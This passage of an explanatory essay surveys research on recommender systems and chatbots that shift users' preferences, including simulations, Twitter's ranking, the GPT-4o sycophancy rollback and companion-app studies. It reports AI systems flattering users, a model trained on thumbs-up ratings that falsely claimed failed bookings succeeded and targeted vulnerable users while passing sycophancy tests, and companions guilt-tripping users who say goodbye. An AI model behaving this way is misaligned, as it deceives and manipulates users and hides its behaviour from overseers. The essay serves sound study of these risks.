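| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, reinforcement learning scored highest when judged by users' tastes at the time and lowest by both other standards. It gathered users who started in one part of the circle into a different part. The myopic recommender moved them the same way, but less. Adding the penalty to reinforcement learning prevented most of this movement. It also lowered the score based on users' tastes at the time by about 30 percent, leaving it only 7 or 8 percent below the myopic recommender's.

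A real company can't observe its users' tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to estimate them from past choices. The model's estimates ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated how well the harmful one served users' initial tastes, scoring it 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08. A company that relied on such estimates might underestimate the damage.

The researchers say they chose a setup in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to change tastes, and that not every real setting will be like this. The experiment shows that the four premises can all hold at once and produce the expected result, but not how often they hold.

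*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulated a recommender of political news. The recommender made 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a point for each click. It trained on five simulated users. The "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance of clicking on either of the others. Showing users articles from the opposing side raised their chance of clicking on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75 percent. This rule is a simplified version of findings from studies in which exposure to opposing views made some people more polarized.

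The recommender learned a three-stage strategy. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it tested different articles to learn whether a user was left-wing or right-wing. In the second quarter, it mostly showed left-wing users right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. It then showed them left-wing articles for the rest of the session, which brought in the extra clicks. With right-wing users it did the reverse.

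This can increase total clicks. Each right-wing article shown to the strong left user reduces expected clicks by 0.3, so seven reduce them by about 2. If those seven articles raised the user's interest to the maximum, the next 15 left-wing articles would get about 5 more clicks than before.

The recommender did not do this to the centrist user, whose tastes it could not change. This supports the researchers' view that it was exploiting its influence rather than simply showing everyone varied articles. It also used the same strategy on users it had not been trained on.

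But the gain was small. Kasirzadeh and Evans found that a crude alternative, which recommended the first ten articles at random and then kept to the best-performing source, earned about as many clicks. This worries them further, because training kept producing the manipulative strategy even though a safer one was nearly as good. It also suggests that a company might lose little by ruling the strategy out, if the real world resembles the simulation.

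### Optimizers that do not look ahead

Some versions of the argument don't apply to many real systems, because those systems don't plan. A recommender that predicts only the next click can't annoy a user now in order to gain clicks later. In the news reader's case, a system that looked only one session ahead would choose reporting, for a 6 instead of a 4. But planning isn't the only way to get the same result.

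Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that selection can produce this effect. They used population-based training, in which many copies of a program learn side by side. At regular intervals, the method replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and makes small random changes to how those copies learn.

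In one test, an agent repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting raised its score by half a point in the current round but lowered it by a full point in the next. The researchers trained each agent to maximize only its current-round score, so it should always have defected, and with ordinary training it nearly always did. But when they copied the highest scorers in large populations at short intervals, the agents often learned to cooperate. Agents that happened to cooperate began the next round better off, so they scored well and were copied without needing to look ahead.

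Cooperation is harmless here, but like the move to clips, it involves a small loss now and a larger gain later. Something similar could happen if a company tested each version of a feed for several months and kept the most popular one, as the café chain did with its menus.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender in which showing people a type of article made them more interested in it, and people who disliked what they saw came back less often. With selection, the recommenders learned to predict clicks faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. At any given accuracy above about 60 percent, selection produced more change than ordinary training did. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left.

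The researchers had built these effects on users into the simulation, so they were testing only whether selection would make them larger. As a remedy, they tried repeatedly moving each learner to a different copy of the environment so that it wouldn't benefit from changes it had caused. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

A system can also change tastes with no incentive to do so. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2024) analysed a recommender that tries to learn users' tastes as if they were fixed, when in fact users are drawn towards whatever it recommends. Under some conditions it still learned their tastes correctly. But the more it stuck with what had worked instead of trying other things, the more polarized users' tastes could become. If a music service notices that a man liked two sad songs and plays him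 twenty more, he may end up preferring sad songs, even though the service gains nothing from the change.

Optimizing over a short horizon can even make matters worse. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clickbait, which gets a click today but makes people trust the recommendations less tomorrow. A system with a short horizon keeps showing it, while one with a longer horizon has an incentive to stop. The paper reports that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

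A longer horizon instead strengthens the incentive to change people's tastes when the change raises later scores. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases in which a person's tastes can change only once and never change back. If the best long-run average score after the change is higher than any average available without it, a system that adds up scores as people give them will gain by causing the change, provided the horizon is long enough. The news reader is one such case, with an average score of 9 after the change and 6 without it. So no single horizon is safe for every kind of influence, and a developer who lengthens it to get rid of clickbait may make it worthwhile for the system to cause slower changes.

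### Do real feeds make people more predictable?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote both of the Carroll papers, made the best-known claim that this is already happening. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he argued that social media algorithms trained to maximize clicks change people's preferences to make their clicks more predictable, rather than only showing them what they already like. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, he argued, so the algorithms push users towards extremes. He listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

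The forum writer zdgroff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change users' preferences but doubted that existing ones did. Making people more predictable seems hard, and the gain might be tiny compared with that from showing them things they already want to click on. An algorithm may also earn many later clicks by introducing someone to a new video channel, but that gives her new information and needn't change her preferences.

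Russell's claim holds only if feeds make people's views more extreme, extreme views make people's clicks easier to predict, and the algorithms push people toward extreme views because their clicks then become easier to predict. Evidence that people see a lot of extreme material doesn't strongly support any of these, because such material may simply get more clicks right away. To test more precisely whether a system is exploiting its influence, Kasirzadeh and Evans ask whether the same training would have produced different recommendations if recommendations couldn't change users' preferences. Researchers can switch that influence off in a simulation but not in a real feed.

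Evidence about real feeds is limited. *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) describes the evidence for the first three as mixed. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders undesirably influence preferences in practice.

*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) is one of the few attempts to test a related idea on a commercial system. It uses about 51 million Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. If Amazon profits from predictable customers, they should have found it harder over time to change their tastes. For users who went from unusually strong interest in a category, such as thrillers, to unusually weak interest, Rystrøm added up the interest their ratings showed in between. A larger total means a user had to do more to signal a change of taste.

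This measure rose clearly over the twenty years. But it could be calculated for only 50,626 users, well under 1 percent of the total. All of them had rated more than 20 books and had changed their tastes. The ratings also contain little information about what Amazon recommended or what people bought without rating. The rise fits the theory, but it might equally reflect changes in who rated books or how they rated them.

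Rystrøm also describes an earlier study of MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommendation site. The study found that the range of films users saw narrowed slightly over time, but less for people who followed the recommendations than for people who didn't. We would expect the reverse if the recommendations were causing the narrowing.

Russell's claim is plausible as a warning about what sufficiently capable systems might do, but it went well beyond the evidence in describing what click-maximizing feeds had already done to people's politics by 2019.

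### Which tastes should the system serve?

Scoring a system by users' current tastes can give it an incentive to change those tastes. Carroll and colleagues examined eight ways of scoring it by other tastes instead and found a serious problem with every one.

One of their examples is a man called Bob, whose recommender can expose him to conspiracy theories. He hates the idea, so the first exposure scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and every later exposure scores 100. If the system adds up his reactions as they occur, its total is positive from the third exposure onward, while leaving him alone would score 0.

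Scoring every response by Bob's initial tastes would prevent this. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist at the start, the system will keep him one. If he starts to have doubts, the highest-scoring response is to talk him out of them. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking him again every month may not help, because he will just repeat the views the system has preserved.

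Judging an AI assistant by a person's original preferences also doesn't always remove its incentive to influence them. In an example the researchers adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but once he did, he would hate it. Judged by his original preferences, the assistant should still push him to become a poet and remain one, however miserable he is.

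The table applies all eight objectives to the news reader.

| Objective | Tastes that count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has at each moment | Rewards moving her to clips |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Rewards it even more, because her first tastes don't count at all |
| Initial reward | Those she started with | Can keep her as she is, or pursue a wish she has outgrown |
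| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had at each moment without the system | Doesn't help her develop better tastes than those, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at each moment, but the system must not affect how they develop | May prevent the system from doing much at all |
| Myopic reward | Those she has now, one step at a time | Can still favour clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
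| Privileged reward | Those that somebody has decided are the right ones | Somebody has to decide, and the system may still influence her |
| ParetoUD | Every set of tastes she could come to have | Often permits nothing |

People often understand an experience better in retrospect, which is a reason to use the final reward, but a reader who rates the sessions after her tastes have changed may no longer count the dissatisfaction she felt during the change. Suppose that once she likes clips, she would give the three mixed sessions a 7. Over ten sessions, the move to clips then scores 3 × 7 + 7 × 9 = 84, against 60 for reporting. It would come out ahead after three sessions, with 21 points against 18, instead of after five.

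ParetoUD is the researchers' own proposal. UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", which requires that the system leave a person at least as well off as she would be without it, judged by every set of tastes she could come to have. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD picks one that can't be made better by some of those tastes without being made worse by others. The move to clips fails because it leaves her worse off by her original tastes. Correcting mistakes in both the reporting and the clips would probably pass. But where a person's possible tastes disagree strongly, doing nothing may be the only policy that passes, as it is for Bob.

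These examples are all small and invented, so they prove that each objective can fail but not that it usually will. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, noting that people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of which of a friend's wishes count when the friend changes. Even so, developers who want a system to influence people for the better have to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. If they avoid that decision, they may end up with a system that leaves people as they are.

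### Good changes can have the same numbers

Much preference change is harmless or welcome. People come to like Trollope, olives and long walks because somebody introduced them to these things. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people always form their preferences partly through interaction with tools, institutions and each other. If they are right, an AI system has no untouched set of wants to serve. They also point out that schools shape children's values on purpose, and that public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking.

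This is a strong objection to any rule that an AI system must never change what people want. Krueger and colleagues accept it too. They write that they don't want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence, and they would rather remove a system's incentive to change preferences than give it an incentive to preserve them.

The four-premise argument doesn't assume that change is bad. The example also works with the two products swapped. A different reader likes clips and rates them 6, sits through three sessions of increasingly serious reporting that he rates 4, and then loves it and rates it 9. The score again rises from 60 to 75, and by his first tastes the ten sessions are again worth only 26. Many people would call this an education. Because both readers produce the same scores, an optimizer will take whichever route is cheaper, and clips are generally cheaper to make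 than in-depth reporting. It will improve people's tastes only where better tastes happen to score higher.

Kanwal and Tran propose that developers regulate how a system influences preferences over time, so that people's values stay coherent, rest on good information and are ones they approve of on reflection. The information requirement is useful, and a preference for clips would fail it if the person learned it from a system that hid the alternatives. Approval is weaker evidence if the system has also influenced what people approve of, a problem Lippke raised about advertising.

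### When the user is also the judge

Developers usually rely on users to tell them when something is wrong. If an app recommends dull articles, ratings fall, and the developers or the training procedure correct the recommendations. This works as long as users keep roughly the same standards.

The reader's ratings in the news app's records would be 4, 4, 4, 9, 9, 9 and so on. A manager would probably conclude that the app had struggled for three sessions and then worked out what she liked. But judged by her original tastes, the sessions she rated 9 were the worst. She is the only person who could have reported the mistake, and she no longer thinks it is one. Collecting more ratings from her would not correct the manager's conclusion, though it would make him more confident in it.

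The same thing can happen with beliefs. Suppose a student uses a chatbot for help with history essays, and it sometimes invents dates. At first she checks the dates and gives a thumbs-down when one is wrong. But the chatbot always sounds sure of itself, so after a while she stops checking. Her ratings improve although the number of false dates hasn't changed. Carroll and colleagues' theory covers cases like this because it treats beliefs and emotions, as well as preferences, as part of what determines a person's ratings.

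Requests can mislead in the same way. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that what a user asks an AI assistant next may partly reflect its earlier replies, so developers shouldn't treat each request as independent evidence of what the user wants. If the student now asks only for quick summaries, it may be because she has learned to expect them. The paper adds that such loops don't always escalate, since other experiences can weaken them. For example, a strict teacher might soon have her checking dates again.

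Developers also train language models on the judgments of people hired to compare answers. A model has little time to change what these annotators want when they see each answer for only a minute or two. But Carroll and colleagues note that annotators judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. Training can therefore reward flattery, an authoritative tone or hiding information, none of which requires a long horizon.

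One way to find such errors is to ask people whom the system hasn't influenced. A historian could check the student's dates and settle whether they are right. The news app could show the clips to new readers who like in-depth reporting, and a string of 2s would show that its regular reader's standards had changed, but someone would still have to judge whether the change was good for her. Uninfluenced people also get harder to find as a system spreads. A company whose app nearly everyone has used for years may have trouble finding any.

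## What happened when AI systems were tuned to please their users

A chatbot tuned to please its users may tell a man that his poor business plan is brilliant. At that point, the tuning has changed only the chatbot's answer. If he believes the answer and borrows money, the chatbot has also changed his judgment. It changes his wants only if months of praise lead him to prefer flatterers to the candid advisers he used to choose. That last change is demand creation in the strict sense. If he always enjoyed flattery, the chatbot is meeting an existing want, though it may be serving him badly.

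Most research on AI systems that please people is about the systems' answers or their users' judgment. Few studies have followed users long enough to see whether their wants changed.

### Twitter's ranking and what users asked for

In early 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting how each user would engage with them, for example by replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared this ranking with what 806 American users said they wanted. The researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then went through all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

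The algorithm's tweets did slightly better on this measure overall than the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but its political tweets did worse, by 0.18. Its political tweets also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Across all topics, its selection contained more hostility between political camps and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it.

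Milli and colleagues then built a different feed from the same tweets, about twenty per person. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted more like it, −1 if they didn't and 0 if they were indifferent, and the feed showed the ten tweets with the highest scores. It contained more happiness and less anger, sadness and anxiety than the algorithm's feed, and was less partisan and hostile.

A drawback of the new feed was that readers saw fewer tweets from their political opponents. This was part of what made the feed more pleasant, and it accounted for almost all of the drop in partisanship. Hostility towards the reader's own side also fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

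This drawback may be avoidable. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, instead of at random, the feed contained much less hostility without showing people more from their own side. They also had very few tweets to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of them. Readers might welcome polite tweets from their opponents if there were some to show them.

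The study shows that ranking by engagement changed what people saw, but it compared the feeds at only one point in time, so it doesn't show whether the ranking also changed what they wanted. Participants used Twitter at least a few times a week and could still say they didn't want the political tweets the algorithm picked, which is mildly reassuring. But we don't know how they would have rated those tweets before they joined Twitter, and the algorithm had probably influenced which accounts they followed.

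### Chips and salad

Twitter sold advertising, but Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a company could make the same mistake even if it wanted only to make its users happy. They compare such a company to a host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have been hoping to have the bowl taken away, though they might have been glad of the refill if it had held salad.

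In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. Each item in a feed has a probability p of being so tempting that she goes straight on to the next without thinking. After each item there is also a probability q that her thoughtful side still has something to gain from another. Once it has had enough, she leaves at the first item that doesn't tempt her. The average session therefore lasts

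1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

items. The first term is what she wanted to watch, and the second is what she watched on impulse after that. If an item is worth v while she still wants more, and her time is worth 1 per item elsewhere, her average gain from a session is

(v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p).

Suppose that v is 1.5 and that she has had enough after ten videos on average, so q is 0.9.

| Videos on the app | Average videos per session | Her gain |
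|---|---|---|
| None are tempting enough to keep her on impulse | 10 | 5 |
| Half are | 11 | 4 |
| Four fifths are | 14 | 1 |
| Nine tenths are | 19 if she opened the app | −4 |
| None are, but better variety means she wants 14 | 14 | 7 |

A company that counts videos can't tell the third row from the last, though she gains seven times as much in the last. As the company fills the app with more tempting videos, she watches more and more, so the strategy seems to be working. But once she foresees that opening the app will leave her worse off, she deletes it.

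Her wants never change in this example. The company misreads them, so this isn't demand creation, though the company's records might look the same in both cases. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using other data, even in small amounts, to learn which content people are glad to have watched. They don't conclude that companies should ban the equivalent of chips. Autoplay, for instance, may be harmless for one kind of video and a nuisance for another.

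### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

Developers can avoid some of these problems by asking users what they think of an answer. OpenAI did this with ChatGPT, but in April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because the update had made the chatbot flatter users.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains the model on several reward signals at once, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

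An invented example shows how a new reward signal can make a flattering answer beat a frank one. Suppose the frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while the flattering answer scores 6 on the main signal and 9 on user ratings. If the main signal makes up 80 percent of the total, the frank answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If it makes up 60 percent, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. The flattering answer wins once user ratings make up more than a third of the total, even though the answers and the users are the same.

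OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test specifically for sycophancy and decided to release the model because of the positive signals from users. It completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. Besides flattering people, the update had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

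We can't be sure how much the thumbs-up data contributed, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. The update also may not have changed anybody's tastes. It was available for only a few days, and people who gave a flattering answer a thumbs-up had probably enjoyed flattery before. In its first account of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

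An earlier experiment showed that training on such ratings could produce much worse behavior than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B, on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. It learned to claim that it had booked flights when the booking had failed, and to encourage drug use in users who wanted encouragement. When only 2 percent of the simulated users rewarded such answers, the model learned to recognize those users and behaved well with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy often found nothing unusual. Because the model is old and the users were simulated, the result is evidence about the training method, not about how often current chatbots behave this way.

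### Advice that takes the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 AI models approved of what users had done or planned to do 49 percent more often, on average, than people did. They also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged that all 2,000 writers were in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases.

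Since the researchers picked only posts that readers had condemned, every disagreement counted against the models, even if the readers had been too harsh. They report that the finding held when they used other people's judgments instead. According to their 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran the tests between March and August 2025 on models that included GPT-4o and GPT-5, so the percentages may not apply to the chatbots people use at the end of 2026.

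The experiments on people will probably take longer to become outdated. In one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed half the chatbots to treat the person's behaviour as justified and half to treat it as unjustified. Afterwards, people who talked to an approving chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other group did. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

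The effects were larger in two further experiments, in which a total of about 1,600 people imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict and read a single reply. Participants trusted the reply more when told that a person, not an AI system, had written it, but this didn't change how much it influenced them. An additional analysis found that 50 percent of participants who received approving replies apologized or admitted fault in a message to the other person, compared with 75 percent of those who received disapproving ones. One reason may be that approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

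These experiments had no neutral chatbot, so a gap of one point could mean that approval made people surer of themselves, that criticism made them less sure, or both. Cheng and colleagues say a neutral group would have been hard to create because people often took neutral replies as approval. We also don't know who was in the wrong in the quarrels discussed in the live conversations. Even so, a person who wants an outside opinion on a quarrel shouldn't get one that depends so heavily on how a company has tuned its chatbot.

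Participants preferred the chatbots that took their side. They rated the answers about 9 percent higher in the live experiment and said they were 13 percent more likely to come back with similar questions. Cheng and colleagues see a perverse incentive, since the behaviour that distorts people's judgment also brings them back. They are probably right about the incentive, but these results don't show that the chatbots created a new want, because people can discover in a single conversation that a product gives them something they have always liked. Researchers would have to follow people for longer to show that flattery makes them want more of it.

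### Chatbots against champion debaters

The approving chatbots changed people's judgment without being used to persuade them of anything in particular, and chatbots that are used to persuade can have a large effect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with human persuaders, including debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

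The table shows how far each group of people moved opinions compared with the control group, in points.

| Human persuaders | Average change | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the topics, researched them in advance and could win up to £1,000. Their coaching consisted of practising against the AI system that had beaten them and seeing the responses it would have given in their place, but the system still won. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the various groups of human persuaders.

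The AI systems' advantage over the coached debaters seems to have come mainly from making more claims, not from a special talent for finding people's weaknesses. An AI system's average reply was 294 words long and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI system to about the same speed and length, it did no better than the debaters. That is somewhat comforting, though a person who receives 300 words of claims every few seconds can't check many of them.

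*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Earlier research had suggested otherwise. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive, and xAI's Grok was the least.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions right after people had spent about a quarter of an hour discussing one policy. People who worry about systems changing preferences usually fear slow influence that nobody notices, and short conversations on a set topic can't measure its strength. Someone who mostly asks a chatbot about recipes and spreadsheets would give it few chances to bring up economic policy, but perhaps many to influence what they buy.

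### Opinions and wants

Hayek argued that no producer can deliberately determine what consumers will want, partly because so many others are influencing them at the same time. The persuasion experiments make his claim less convincing. One more commercial usually has almost no effect on a household, but a chatbot can often change someone's mind in fifteen minutes of conversation, and it can do this with millions of people.

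Still, moving an average opinion by about 13 points is far from determining it, and more than half of the initial opponents did not become supporters. Also, nobody in these conversations argued for the other side. Two rival campaigns with equally good chatbots might largely cancel each other out, as Hayek would have expected. His argument works less well if rival companies' chatbots all earn better ratings by flattering people, because then they push in the same direction.

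A more basic limit is that changing someone's opinion doesn't necessarily change what they want. Suppose a tenant favours rent control because he wants cheaper housing. A chatbot convinces him that rent control would discourage building, and he turns against it, but he wants cheaper housing as much as before. If what the chatbot told him was true, it did what the pharmacist did by telling customers that the cheap packet contained the same drug.

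Another experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues comes closer to measuring what people want because it involved real money. An AI system was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a fundraising firm at getting people to donate to Save the Children. Some donors may have come to care more about children in need, while others may have already cared and learned that a donation would help. The size of the donation doesn't show which happened, just as a rise in sales doesn't show whether an advertisement informed buyers or changed their tastes.

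### When the user says goodbye

Some companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, respond to a goodbye by trying to keep the conversation going. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six of these apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4 percent of the replies to the goodbye were emotionally manipulative. Some complained that the user was leaving too soon, and others implied that the companion would suffer. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, produced none.

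The researchers then tried these tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each person talked to a companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes.

| Kind of reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hint that the companion has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
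| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Claim that the companion needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer, but the researchers found no sign that people stayed because they were enjoying themselves. In a sample of those who kept writing, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were just being polite. One person whose companion had pleaded with them not to go answered, "You take care of yourself too".

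A company that measured engagement would count these extra messages as a success, although most of the people who sent them still wanted to go. The hint about one more thing is a partial exception, because it worked through curiosity, which everyone in the sample who received it and kept writing showed. The companion had created a small want that only it could satisfy, like the free pack of cards that is two short of a set. But this want usually lasted a minute or two, and there is no reason to think it changed what people would choose the next day.

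The experiment was also artificial in one respect, since people said goodbye because the researchers told them to, not because they needed to leave. The tactics may also drive customers away, because people can punish a seller for a trick they notice, as with loot boxes. In a later experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the same tactics made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app. The clinging and coercive replies provoked the worst reactions.

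### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

The best evidence on wants comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They made five versions of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, using a steering vector, a set of numbers that makes the model warmer when added to its internal calculations and colder when subtracted. The versions ranged from a formal one that avoided personal talk to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to build a relationship. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version and one topic, either personal matters or politics, for a conversation of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

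After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per conversation and ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19. People never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful than the relationship-avoiding ones.

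But people became more attached to the warm versions. They reported an average of 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and this gap grew over the month. At the end, their interest in having an AI companion in future was also nearly 6 points higher. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had just one conversation each, and a month later the chatbot's warmth had made no clear difference to their interest in AI companions.

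This is evidence of demand creation in the strict sense. Kirk and colleagues randomly varied the product, and people who used one version for a month came to want more of that kind of product. Their desire extended beyond the experiment's chatbot to AI companions in general, so it may pass Bowles's test that a changed preference should explain behaviour in new situations. However, people only reported what they intended to do, and the study didn't check whether they later signed up for a companion app.

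The pattern also differs from the one in the streaming service and the news app, where listeners and readers grew fonder of the cheap product, so their ratings went up. Here people liked the warm chatbot less over time but wanted it more, which is closer to the smoker whose cigarettes give less pleasure than they used to. People grew to like the plain, formal chatbot. At least in this case, a company that scored its chatbots on satisfaction over a month would still have rated the warm ones higher, but by a smaller margin than a company that scored only the first conversation, so it would have had less reason to make them warm.

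Kirk and colleagues also looked at how each person's feelings changed. For 23.0 percent of people, wanting rose while liking fell, a combination the researchers regard as a sign of dependency. That sounds like a lot, but it is less than we would expect by chance. Wanting rose for 68.2 percent of people and liking fell for 41.1 percent, so if the two were unrelated, both would happen for

0.682 × 0.411 ≈ 28 percent.

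In most people, liking and wanting moved together. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. About one more person in every 23 showed the worrying combination with a relationship-seeking chatbot than with one that avoided relationships. When the conversations were also about personal matters, the difference was about one in 11.

The warm chatbots improved people's moods right after a conversation, but a month of use had no clear effect on average, good or bad, on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being. People who talked about personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who talked about politics. A comparison with the one-conversation trial suggests that the gap arose because the people who talked about politics had improved, though the researchers hadn't assigned people to the two trials at random.

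These results probably matter outside the experiment, because a third of the participants had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general chatbots such as ChatGPT. When Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, the newer ones tended to be more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model was a little more than halfway from the unaltered Llama model to the moderately warm version that people found most appealing and became most attached to. Companies may have made their models this warm simply by training them on people's reactions to single conversations, where warmth is most attractive.

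### Rules and revenue

AI companies have written rules against some of this. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude not to flatter people or optimize for engagement or reliance. OpenAI reorganized a similar document, the Model Spec, in October 2026 around values that include honesty, human agency and care.

Rules like these help only if companies follow them in training and when deciding what to release. The Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy at the time of the GPT-4o incident, but OpenAI's release checks did not test for it, and the company gave more weight to good user ratings than to its own experts' doubts. OpenAI later said it would add such tests and hold back a model that behaved badly even if its A/B test results were good.

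OpenAI also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Judging by the four-week trial, that would help with warmth, because people's enthusiasm for it fades. But it would not help where people grow to like what they are given, as the news reader did with short clips. The promise to let expert judgment overrule good ratings is therefore more valuable, though harder to keep when a rival's chatbot is more popular.

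How a chatbot earns money affects how tempting it is for the company to break such rules. As with other apps, advertising rewards long use, while a flat subscription mainly rewards keeping the customer. A chatbot company also pays for the computing behind each additional answer. The companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested had different mixes of advertising and subscription income.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye | Carried advertising | Sold premium extras |
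|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No | Yes |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

The two apps with the highest rates of manipulation carried advertising, but so did Chai, which had the lowest rate of the five that manipulated users. Replika had no advertising, and its rate was 31 percent. Flourish had neither advertising nor extras to sell, but it was also a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider the public good as well as profit. We can't tell from one app which of these differences kept it from manipulating users to stay.
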